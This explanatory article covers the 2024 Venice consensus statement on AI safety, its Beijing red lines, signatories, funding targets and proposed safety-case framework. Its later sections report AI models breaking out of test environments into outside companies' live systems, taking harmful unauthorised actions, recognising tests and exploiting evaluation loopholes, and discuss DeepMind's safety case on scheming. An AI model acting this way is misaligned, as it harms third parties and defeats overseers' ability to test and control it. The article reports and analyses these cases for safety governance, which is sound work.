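# The 2024 Venice Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good

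## The Venice meeting, its signatories and what it took from Beijing

The Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good is a policy document that Chinese, Western and Singaporean experts signed in Venice in September 2024. It came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings where Chinese and Western scientists discuss extreme risks from artificial intelligence and publish a joint text. AI safety here means preventing catastrophes caused by people misusing a powerful system or losing control of it. Four professors convened the series: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the American non-profit FAR.AI, hosted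 the Venice meeting with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals to states. Under emergency preparedness agreements, national AI safety authorities (state bodies that test or oversee advanced AI) would commit to model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires. A tripwire is a condition, agreed in advance, that triggers a set response. Under a safety assurance framework, developers would have to make a high-confidence case that a very capable model is safe before releasing it. Global funds would pay for independent research into safety and into verification, meaning ways to check a developer's or state's safety claims without relying on its word.

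Much of this goes back to the first dialogue, held in October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. (Gardels's article for Noema magazine, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, mistakenly places the dialogue itself at Bletchley Park.) FAR.AI Staff (2023), in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, announced the result as a joint strategy. According to *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, the participants wanted compulsory registration of models above a capability threshold, outside audits, and red lines that would lead to a system's termination if crossed. They did not yet specify the red lines.

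### The five red lines of the Beijing statement

That came at the second dialogue, on 10 and 11 March 2024, which the Safe AI Forum held with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre. Twenty-four people signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing statement. A red line is something no AI system should do or be able to do, whoever builds it. There are five:

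- Autonomous replication or improvement. A system must not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
- Power seeking. A system must not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development. A system must not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", nor breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
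- Cyberattacks. A system must not be able to carry out, on its own, attacks "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- Deception. A system must not be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely, or how able, it is to cross the other four lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception limit what a system is able to do, so a model could breach them even while unused, whereas the line on power seeking limits what a system does. A regulator would need capability tests for the first three and a record of behaviour for the fourth. Several of the lines also rely on words such as "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently" without a measure for them. The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and promised to extend it at later dialogues.

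To enforce the lines, they wanted governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above some threshold of computing power or capability. Governments would then know about the most advanced AI within their borders and have some means of stopping dangerous models from spreading. Reluctant countries would face pressure through trade, because each country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its rules against global standards.

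The Beijing rule put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems would not cross a red line, for example through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. Inconclusive evidence would count against the developer, whereas a software company can usually sell a product until somebody shows that it does harm.

### What Venice kept, added and put off

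Six months later, the task in Venice was to turn these demands into procedures. FAR.AI's notice, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), describes the meeting's focus as enforcement mechanisms for the Beijing red lines. The Beijing and Venice texts compare as follows.

| Matter | Beijing, March 2024 | Venice, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Five, with a promise of more | The Beijing lines, by reference; no new ones |
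| Registration | National, immediate, above compute or capability thresholds | One of a minimum set of measures for all states, with disclosure and tripwires |
| Burden of proof | On developers | On developers, who answer to a domestic authority |
| Form of proof | Tests, guarantees or mathematical proofs | A safety case: a structured argument with evidence |
| Early-warning thresholds | None | Capability levels at which a model may cross, or come close to crossing, a red line |
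| After release | No specific duties | Monitoring, incident databases, automatic checks while a model runs |
| International institutions | "Multilateral institutions and agreements", without detail | A body that brings AI safety authorities together |
| Market access | Depends on an international audit of national rules | One example of an incentive for later use |
| Checks between states | Audit of each other's regulations | Research into ways to verify each other's safety claims |
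| Safety funding | At least a third of AI research budgets | "A significant fraction" of global AI research spending |
| Benefits of AI | Broad access and sharing | No provision |

The early-warning thresholds do more than any other addition to make the red lines usable. With only a red line, a regulator learns of trouble after a model has crossed it. A threshold set below the line gives earlier warning and helps determine how much scrutiny each model needs. Models below the threshold would go through limited testing. For models above it, developers would have to provide a safety case, and states could require independent experts to approve it before any further training or release.

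Elsewhere the Venice statement is milder than the Beijing one. The March signatories wrote that market access *should* depend on compliance. In September, the Venice signatories wrote that states *could* impose this condition "over time", as one example of "incentives and penalty mechanisms". The call for immediate registration became a proposal that states agree on registration through a new international body. This may simply be realistic, since the authorities that were supposed to do the work hardly existed in most countries, and the Venice signatories asked states to create them as an initial step. Still, a government could accept most of the Venice text without doing anything soon.

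The signatories left much for later. They gave no figures for the thresholds and wrote that scientists still had to build further consensus on the red lines. They did not say who would set up the international body, or where. They left checks on other states' claims to "the future" and comprehensive verification to an unspecified point after that. The statement's most far-reaching idea, an international regime to *prevent* the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe, gets one sentence and is meant for "the longer term".

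The removal of the passages on benefits is harder to explain. In Beijing, the signatories had paired control of dangerous technology with broad access to useful technology. That pairing matters a great deal to Chinese diplomacy. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* records that Foreign Minister Wang Yi used a United Nations summit, later in the month of the Venice meeting, to announce a plan for helping developing countries build AI capacity. A text that deals only with risk is easier to draft, but it offers less to governments that have no frontier developers to regulate.

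### Three days at the Casa dei Tre Oci

The sources differ by a day on when the meeting began. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”* (2024), an account from the institute Ya-Qin Zhang heads, gives 5 to 8 September. So does Meaghan Tobin's report for the New York Times, which Portside's *Sunday Science* reprinted. FAR.AI gives 6 to 8 September, which better fits the three days of sessions the organisers describe.

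The scientists spent the first day discussing the nature of the risks, early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance, and drafted the statement from those sessions. On the second day they presented the text to policy experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and the group discussed how governments might take it up. Robinson and Cuéllar both signed, but the order of events suggests that they endorsed the scientists' text more than they negotiated it.

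Some of the best-known signatories took part remotely, including Geoffrey Hinton, the third Turing Award winner on the list; Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs; Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the Chinese government; and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhou Bowen, director of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory, gave a talk in Venice, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025). He is not listed as a signatory, but two of his researchers are.

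The statement was published in two English versions. IDAIS issued the official text, which Tsinghua AIR reproduced alongside an official Chinese translation. Noema, whose editor-in-chief co-founded the Berggruen Institute, published a version that differs in a few places. Some of the differences are trivial, but others are substantive, chiefly those in the funding target and the definition of a safety case. Below, "the Venice statement" refers to the official text.

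### Who signed, and for whom

The list on IDAIS's dialogues page has 31 names. Another list has 33 because it includes Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Zhang's absence from the shorter list looks like a mistake, since he convened the meeting, attended it and publicly promoted the outcome. It is less clear whether Song should be on the list.

Eleven of the 31 signatories are based in China, two in Singapore and eighteen in North America or Europe. More than half are researchers at universities or laboratories. Six worked for the organisations that ran the event: four for the Safe AI Forum, one for FAR.AI and one for the Berggruen Institute. The total number of signatures therefore overstates outside support for the statement.

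Most of the political signatories are former officials, and Robinson and Fu Ying are the most senior. Those with current public responsibilities came from Singapore. Ong Chen Hui is an assistant chief executive of the state's media and technology regulator, and Kwok-Yan Lam directs the country's AI safety institute. Sebastian Hallensleben chaired the committee that writes Europe's technical standards for AI. The list includes no serving member of the American or Chinese government, but several of the Chinese signatories work at state-funded institutes that advise the Chinese government.

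Industry had a smaller part in Venice than in Beijing. Four people from Chinese companies signed the Beijing statement: the chief executives of the model developer Zhipu AI and the security firm RealAI, the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the chairman of the software group AsiaInfo. Only one signed in Venice, Zhipu's chief scientist Tang Jie, who is also a professor at Tsinghua. The only signatory from a Western developer was Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who also holds a post at New York University and had not signed in Beijing. The fifteen people who signed both the Beijing statement in March and the Venice statement in September were academics, policy scholars and organisers, and none came from a company that builds frontier models.

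IDAIS prints affiliations under the signatories' names, but the statement's text contains no undertaking by a company, university or government. It is a set of recommendations, nearly all of them for states. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* made the same point about the Beijing statement, observing that Zhipu and ByteDance were not committing to any concrete safety measures. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) recounts that Zhipu did make a pledge as a company in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit and so promised to put safeguards on its own large models. Tang's and Bowman's signatures are evidence of what two senior researchers thought states should require of firms like theirs.

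### Reception, and the claim of influence on governments

The organisers released the statement in mid-September, and the New York Times covered it on the 16th. Tobin's report focused on the lack of any plan for an emergency. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, a signatory, asked "who are you going to call?" if models began to improve themselves six months from now. Futurism's coverage was friendly but described the statement as strong on remedies and relatively vague about the risks. That criticism is fair if the Venice text is read alone, because it names loss of control and malicious use, adds a few lines on unpredictable interactions between AI systems, and leaves the rest to the Beijing list, which readers have to look up.

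Gardels, a co-founder of the institute that had just hosted the meeting, made the largest claim for it. He compared IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, which began bringing together scientists from both sides of the Cold War in 1957 and which he credits with influencing several arms control treaties. The comparison is demanding because Pugwash earned its reputation through the treaties that governments later signed.

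Ya-Qin Zhang suggested that IDAIS was already passing that test. In FAR.AI's notice, he called the IDAIS statements "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, in drawing up policies and regulations, but he named no document. FAR.AI published the remark on 15 September 2024, a week after the meeting closed, so he must have meant the earlier statements.

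The Chinese record from 2024 gives him limited support. In July the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI, and Sheehan notes that it did so in a passage on large-scale threats to public safety. Some later commentary touched on the control of large models, but the official explainer covered jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. On 9 September, the day after the Venice meeting ended, a Chinese standards committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework whose risks include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These risks plainly overlap with the Beijing red lines, but Concordia AI found that the framework's technical measures mostly do not address them. The committee also presented the framework as a way to carry out President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, which dates from 18 October 2023, before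 the first IDAIS statement. The Initiative already included the demand that AI remain under human control, which a government expert committee under Xue Lan had also made in 2021.

A closer match appeared in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, launched in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reprints a document from the launch. The document seeks "scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" and proposes early-warning thresholds for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Both ideas appear together in the Venice statement, in nearly the same words. The document's introduction also follows Venice in noting a will to cooperate "despite geopolitical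 tensions". The parallels are too close for coincidence, though the document does not mention IDAIS by name. The parallel on thresholds is weaker in the Chinese version, which mentions early warning about such systems but not thresholds.

How much this proves depends on who wrote it. Singer and colleagues identify Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng as notable figures in building the association, and all four had signed in Venice. Institutes that Yao and Xue lead hosted the launch. The association says it has government backing, but its exact relationship to the state is unclear, and in mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own. So the document shows that IDAIS signatories brought their language into a body that represents China abroad, but not that a ministry adopted it at home. Singer and colleagues think the group may be reaching the leadership, citing an April 2025 Politburo study session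 whose official summary called for risk warning and emergency response systems. None of these accounts identifies a Chinese law or regulation that cites an IDAIS statement, and Zhang did not say which other governments he meant.

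## What it means to call AI safety a global public good

Economists call something a public good if it passes two tests. It is non-excludable if nobody can keep others from benefiting once it exists, and non-rival if one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. A global public good passes both tests between countries. The theory goes back to a 1954 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. Crossing the two tests gives four kinds of good, which Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, illustrate with international examples:

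| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private good: a cross-border oil reserve | Common good: ocean fish stocks |
| Non-rival | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate |

Both properties come in degrees, as Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*. A patented discovery, for example, is excludable until the patent expires.

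### From global risks to a global good

The Venice signatories gave the concept a single sentence. The global nature of the risks, IDAIS wrote, makes it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good" and to work towards global governance. The phrase was not new. In the statement of the first dialogue, IDAIS (2023) had already used it, adding that developers and states should share advances in safety widely. Neither text explains why the label fits. Written out in full, the Venice argument runs roughly as follows:

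1. A catastrophe from advanced AI could harm every country, whoever built the system. (Stated.)
2. Whoever lowers that risk lowers it for all countries and cannot leave any of them out. (Unstated.)
3. One country's protection takes nothing from another's. (Unstated.)
4. AI safety is therefore a global public good. (Stated.)
5. States that each follow their own interest will supply too little of it. (Unstated.)
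6. Joint governance can supply more, at a cost worth paying. (Unstated, although the signatories do say that cooperation is achievable.)
7. States should therefore work towards global governance. (Stated.)

If "AI safety" means the absence of a global catastrophe, it is hard to deny that no country can be excluded from the benefit and that one country's benefit does not reduce another's. The argument depends mainly on the claim that self-interested states will provide too little safety, because a state can still be willing to provide a good that is global and public.

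Suppose that each of ten states can pay 10 for a safety programme, and that each programme gives every state a benefit of 3. One programme is worth 30 in total, but a state that pays alone gets back only 3 and loses 7. If all ten pay, each receives 30 and comes out 20 ahead. But if one state stops paying, it still receives 27 from the other nine programmes at no cost, so it comes out 27 ahead instead of 20. Each state therefore does better by not paying, so no programme is funded and no state receives any benefit.

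If one state instead gains 12 from each programme, perhaps because it has more people and wealth at risk, it will pay 10 for a programme whatever the others do, and the other nine will each gain 3 for free. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". The shortfall shrinks but does not disappear, because none of the other nine has a reason to add a second programme, even though it would be worth 39 to the group.

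Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may be in this position with AI. A great power could enforce safety standards for its own benefit, keep its technological lead, and protect everyone else as a side effect. They also warn that great powers acting separately may speed up the race between them, an effect not included in the arithmetic above.

### Which parts of AI safety pass the tests

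The absence of a catastrophe is both non-rival and non-excludable. So is research once someone chooses to publish it. Evaluation tools, which test what a model can do, are non-rival like other software, but they are club goods until released because their owners can restrict access. Sometimes owners should, since a developer could train a model on leaked questions. A secure model, one that outsiders cannot easily steal or misuse, is mostly a club good for the company and its paying customers, though it also protects the people an attacker would have harmed. The computing power and skilled staff needed for all this work are rival and excludable.

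Blomquist and colleagues read the Venice statement as treating safety protocols and verification mechanisms as the public good. The text gives little support for this reading. Outside the title, the phrase "public good" appears only in the sentence about global risks, where it most naturally refers to the absence of catastrophe. Protocols are then a means to that good, and they can be secret or scarce even if the good itself is public. Blomquist and colleagues make the same distinction elsewhere in their report.

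How much a state's contribution achieves depends on how the states' efforts combine. In the example above, they add up. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that some goods depend instead on the best single effort and others on the weakest, and Scott Barrett later applied this distinction to global problems. If nine states make an effort of 10 and the tenth makes an effort of 2, the total is 92, the best is 10 and the weakest is 2.

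When one success serves everybody, the outcome depends on the best effort. For example, researchers would only have to invent one workable method for proving mathematically that an advanced AI system is safe. It therefore makes sense to concentrate money on the most capable teams and make sure the result reaches everyone. One privileged state could pay for this work.

States need a rule for sharing costs when a public good depends on their combined contributions, as with test results and incident data that accumulate slowly. Blomquist and colleagues also put common assessment standards in this category, because developers could otherwise move to countries with lighter rules.

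Preventing a catastrophe seems to depend more on the weakest effort, since one careless developer could undo the caution of all the others. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic, quoted in The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*, make this point about slowing AI down. They say that several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that a company that paused alone would mostly hand the lead to someone else. A rich state therefore has to raise the lowest standard, through help or pressure, because spending more on its own models cannot solve the problem.

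The incentives also change. If each state gains 20 only when all ten pay 10, each will gladly pay as long as it trusts the other nine to do so. The obstacle is then mistrust more than free-riding, which is the best argument for the Venice signatories' attention to verification. It also helps that safety depends only on the weakest effort among those able to build dangerous systems, who are far fewer than emitters of carbon dioxide.

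### Three difficulties

Blomquist and colleagues find the concept useful but raise several problems with it. One is that if safety is treated as a collective responsibility, nobody may feel obliged to provide it. It is now clear that the companies and states building the most advanced systems must make them safe, and talk of collective responsibility might blur that. The best reply is that "public" describes who benefits from a good and leaves open who is responsible for providing it. A stable climate is a public good, and governments can still tax power stations. The Venice signatories likewise kept the burden of proof on developers. This answers the objection in principle, but climate negotiations give little reason to think that states will separate who benefits from who is responsible in practice.

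A harder problem is that research into a model's internal workings can both improve oversight and help engineers build a stronger model, which the report calls the "safety-capability paradox". A government that shares such work may help a rival build stronger models, and a company can relabel ordinary product research as safety research. In response, the report lists work that states can separate from capabilities fairly well, including monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response and shutdown mechanisms. States could share these openly and pass more sensitive findings through trusted intermediaries.

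That is a good place to start, but technical alignment, the attempt to make systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, is on the report's list of entangled work and may matter most. The boundary has not become clearer since. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, drafted a definition for regulation but conceded that the line is too fuzzy for a perfect one. They would rather the definition cover some harmless work than miss some capabilities research.

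The remaining difficulty is that poorer countries may see safety rules as a barrier to development, as they saw limits on emissions. Climate negotiators answered that objection with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". The Venice Statement partly answers it in a similar way, because its heavy duties apply only above a threshold of capability that few developers reach, while a catastrophe would affect everyone. However, a country without a regulator could still lose from the minimum measures and the possible limits on market access, and the statement includes no promise of shared benefits to compensate it.

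### AI itself as a public good

Calling AI safety a global public good is different from calling AI itself one. On 26 September 2024, less than three weeks after the Venice meeting, 21 researchers and policy specialists signed the Manhattan Declaration at the United Nations. According to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”*, they wanted to foster AI as a global public good that helps with health, education and other development goals. Yoshua Bengio, who had convened the Venice meeting, co-sponsored the declaration.

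He could support both without contradiction because they are different kinds of claim. The Venice thesis describes an incentive problem: everyone benefits from safety, so too few will pay for it. The Manhattan claim expresses a hope about distribution. It would be false as a description, since a company can refuse access to its model and every user takes up computing power that others could use. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stops the company from refusing access, but each user still takes up computing power.

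The hope has since appeared in official documents. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states promised to develop open AI models that benefit society, and China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 describes AI as a potential international public good. But Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes in the foreword to the report by Stinckwich and colleagues that no AI system has yet been formally recognized as a digital public good, a UN-backed label for open technology that serves development.

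People easily confuse the claim that AI safety is a global public good with the claim that AI itself is one. Gardels introduced the Venice proposals as common ground for regulating "AI as a global public good", but the signatories had applied the term to AI safety. The difference matters for policy, because a government that wants to spread AI will favour open release, while one that wants to prevent a catastrophe may have to keep the most dangerous models from spreading.

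### Separating safety from competition

If a rival's accident can harm you, you gain by helping the rival avoid it. The signatories therefore called on states to treat AI safety as a cooperative field, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition" over capabilities. They asked states to exempt safety research from that competition but did not challenge the competition itself.

Some evidence suggests that such an exemption can work. In May 2025 researchers published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (SCAI, 2025), a list of technical problems in assessing AI systems, making them trustworthy and controlling them. Euronews (2025) reported that people from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had attended the conference that produced it, along with leaders from eleven countries, including the United States and China. Still, a government gives up very little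 by agreeing on research topics, and a harder test would be sharing a result that also improves a competitor's models.

By 2026 some people inside the industry doubted that the separation was enough. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports insiders saying that the race itself may be impossible to reconcile with safety. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes the letter as its starting point. The speed of the competition matters because protected safety research does little good if capabilities advance too fast for anyone to use its results.

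### The funds and the one-third target

Theory predicts that states and companies will spend too little on safety, and the Venice signatories proposed Global AI Safety and Verification Funds as a remedy. In 2023, IDAIS had already asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and government agencies to fund outside research in at least the same proportion. The Beijing signatories repeated the figure.

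The version of the Venice text that Gardels published in Noema keeps the one-third figure but uses it for the eventual size of the independent funds relative to AI research and development. A developer could meet the Beijing target by paying its own staff, whereas the Noema target would require somebody to give an enormous sum to outsiders. The official text has only "a significant fraction", which is too vague for anyone to show that a government fell short. None of the statements bases the one-third figure on an estimate of what safety research needs.

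Current philanthropic giving is tiny by comparison. The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of philanthropic funders, add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, some overlap, and they exclude governments and the companies' own safety teams. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in AI in the United States alone at $285.9 billion for 2025. The philanthropic total for 2025 equals about 0.2% of that investment, whereas a third would be about $95 billion. Investment is not the same as research spending, so the comparison shows only the order of magnitude.

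Governments could not easily fill the gap. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants for all kinds of AI from 2013 to 2024. Funding on the scale of a third would therefore need company money, but the Venice text is inconsistent about whether companies should contribute. Its summary says that governments and philanthropists should pay, to keep the research independent, while the detailed section adds corporations.

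Even philanthropy is not fully separate from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation, which the bulletin expects to give $250 million in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that other major donors also hold much of their wealth in AI. A crash in AI share prices could therefore shrink the safety budget.

Anthropic published one of the few figures available from inside the companies in its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power that the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That is less than a fifth of the Beijing target, though the two measures differ. Anthropic also cautioned that safety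 research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), so safety's share of the company's money or staff may be higher.

Some recent proposals replace the minimum for safety with a limit on everything else. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have independent auditors check the figures, and move capacity from capabilities research to safety and serving customers. A regulator could enforce the split if it could tell the categories apart.

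The economic model in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives qualified support for fixing a share in advance. Among the constant shares Gan tested, committing to one before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless safety work also advances capabilities, which is the entanglement Blomquist and colleagues describe.

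## The safety assurance framework: how developers would show that red lines are not crossed

The safety assurance framework is the part of the Venice statement that proposes duties for developers, both before and after they release a very capable model. The signatories asked for some steps much more firmly than others.

### One model's path through the scheme

The Venice Statement says that frontier AI developers must show their own country's authorities that no system they build or release will cross a red line of the kind listed in the Beijing statement. This is the only duty in this part of the text that uses the word "must". Nearly everything else is worded with "should" or "could".

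Under the Venice Statement, states should require developers to test regularly for concerning capabilities. Outside auditors should check the results before release, with enough access to the company's staff, systems and records to verify its claims. The statement does not limit these audits to the most capable models, but it calls for a high-confidence safety case only for models above the early-warning threshold. For sufficiently advanced systems, the case should also cover staff incentives and who is accountable inside the company. The statement says independent experts "could" approve the case, but without that optional step, nobody has explicit power to reject a weak one.

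Monitoring continues after release and could include ongoing automated assessment of the model's behaviour, a central database of incidents, and reports on where critical systems use AI. While the model is running, automatic checks should also confirm that the assumptions in the safety case still hold, and shut the model down safely if someone uses it in a setting the case did not cover. For instance, if a case assumes that a model cannot reach the internet, an open connection should trigger a shutdown.

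The signatories also suggested that states could give engineers an individual duty to protect the public interest, like that of doctors and lawyers. Unlike doctors, AI engineers have no licence to lose if they break this duty, and the signatories did not say who would discipline them. Still, the duty could give employees a stronger basis for objecting. According to a New York Times report cited in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into an outside company's systems.

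Finally, countries should work towards recognising each other's frameworks, so that a safety case accepted in one could count in another. This would spare developers duplicate work, but each country would then depend on the least strict regulator whose judgement it accepted.

### An early warning at OpenAI

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in 2026 was close to a real-world test of the threshold idea. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in early August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded testing, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and slowed Astra's development until safeguards were ready.

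By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra reached the critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model at this level as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without a human directing it at every stage. OpenAI still planned to release Astra, with limits on its most powerful cyber tools and automatic checks on its actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when an action is flagged, ChatGPT users may have to review it, while for customers who connect their own software the task stops. OpenAI warned that the checks could also interrupt legitimate work.

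The warning came before OpenAI was certain, and the company tightened controls at once, much as the Venice signatories wanted. However, OpenAI set the threshold, judged whether Astra had reached it and chose the response. It also treats its highest level as a reason to strengthen safeguards, whereas a red line is a prohibition.

### Why passing tests is not enough

The signatories wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. Part of the problem is statistical. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in a million independent trials is (1 − *p*) to the power of a million, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3 in a million. A developer who sees no failures in those trials can therefore rule out only rates above about 3 in a million, at 95% confidence. A rate of 3 in a million would mean about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the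 limit to one failure in a billion uses would take about three billion trials without a failure.

This calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind do not help.

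Anthropic found a related gap in 2026, when several of its Claude models entered outside systems during security tests. In its September assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The audits had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When researchers later recreated the situation, the model from the worst incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so it is unclear how well the 30% figure predicts behaviour in real use.

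### What would count as proof

The official text defines a safety case as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that a system's design is safe. In the Noema version, which Gardels published, developers must show that the design achieves "a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner". Noema's definition therefore depends on the risk itself rather than on whether experts are persuaded. Neither definition includes a number, and the official one doesn't specify which experts would have to agree, even though experts disagree widely about the risks.

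Both versions describe their standard as common practice in other safety-critical engineering, which is only partly true. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The definition they quote requires a structured argument backed by evidence, but the argument need not be quantitative. They also object that AI safety cases mostly justify the release of a finished model, whereas engineers in established industries start the case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

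The Venice framework avoids some of this criticism because it covers the system's design, the company's organisation and the period after release. But according to the statement's summary, the safety case is due only before deployment.

The demand for high confidence is hard to satisfy because a safety case can have many parts that must all hold. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a cyber misuse case with seven such parts. To be 95% confident in the whole, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With a hundred parts at that level, confidence in the whole would fall to about 50%.

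A developer can be more confident in a claim if several independent arguments support it. If two independent arguments are each 90% certain, the chance that both fail is 1%. But two sets of tests are not independent if a model can recognise both as tests, because they share that weakness. Barrett and colleagues left open whether any practical method can reach the confidence that catastrophic risks require.

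Google DeepMind has published one of the most complete attempts so far. In its safety case, DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It reasons that a model would need both awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so, and tests indicated that Gemini did not have both. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers praised the company for publishing the case and for explaining its reasoning unusually clearly. They also found serious gaps. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and the reviewers could not tell whether the case had played any part in the decision to release the model.

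The reviewers' most damaging objection was to the premise in DeepMind's argument that an AI system needs stealth to cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither accident involved concealment, so an AI system with similar access might also cause severe harm without it.

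None of this work contains a safety case that meets the official Venice standard. DeepMind's publication provides some of the transparency described in Noema's version, but it does not show that the probability of harm is low. Even this much openness is rare. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers do not give safety cases to customers who build the developers' models into their own products. It also warns that AI-written documents can look coherent even when no one understands the system.

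A state that applied the official standard strictly would therefore have to block every model above the threshold, at least for now. Some signatories might welcome that. A government worried about falling behind would more likely accept weaker cases, and the "must" in the text would then require much less in practice.

### Did the 2026 security tests cross the cyberattack line?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that one was GPT-5.6 Sol and another was an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents, all in tests that a contractor had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Meta disclosed a similar case in August (Office of Rep. Lieu,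 *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute reported another, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

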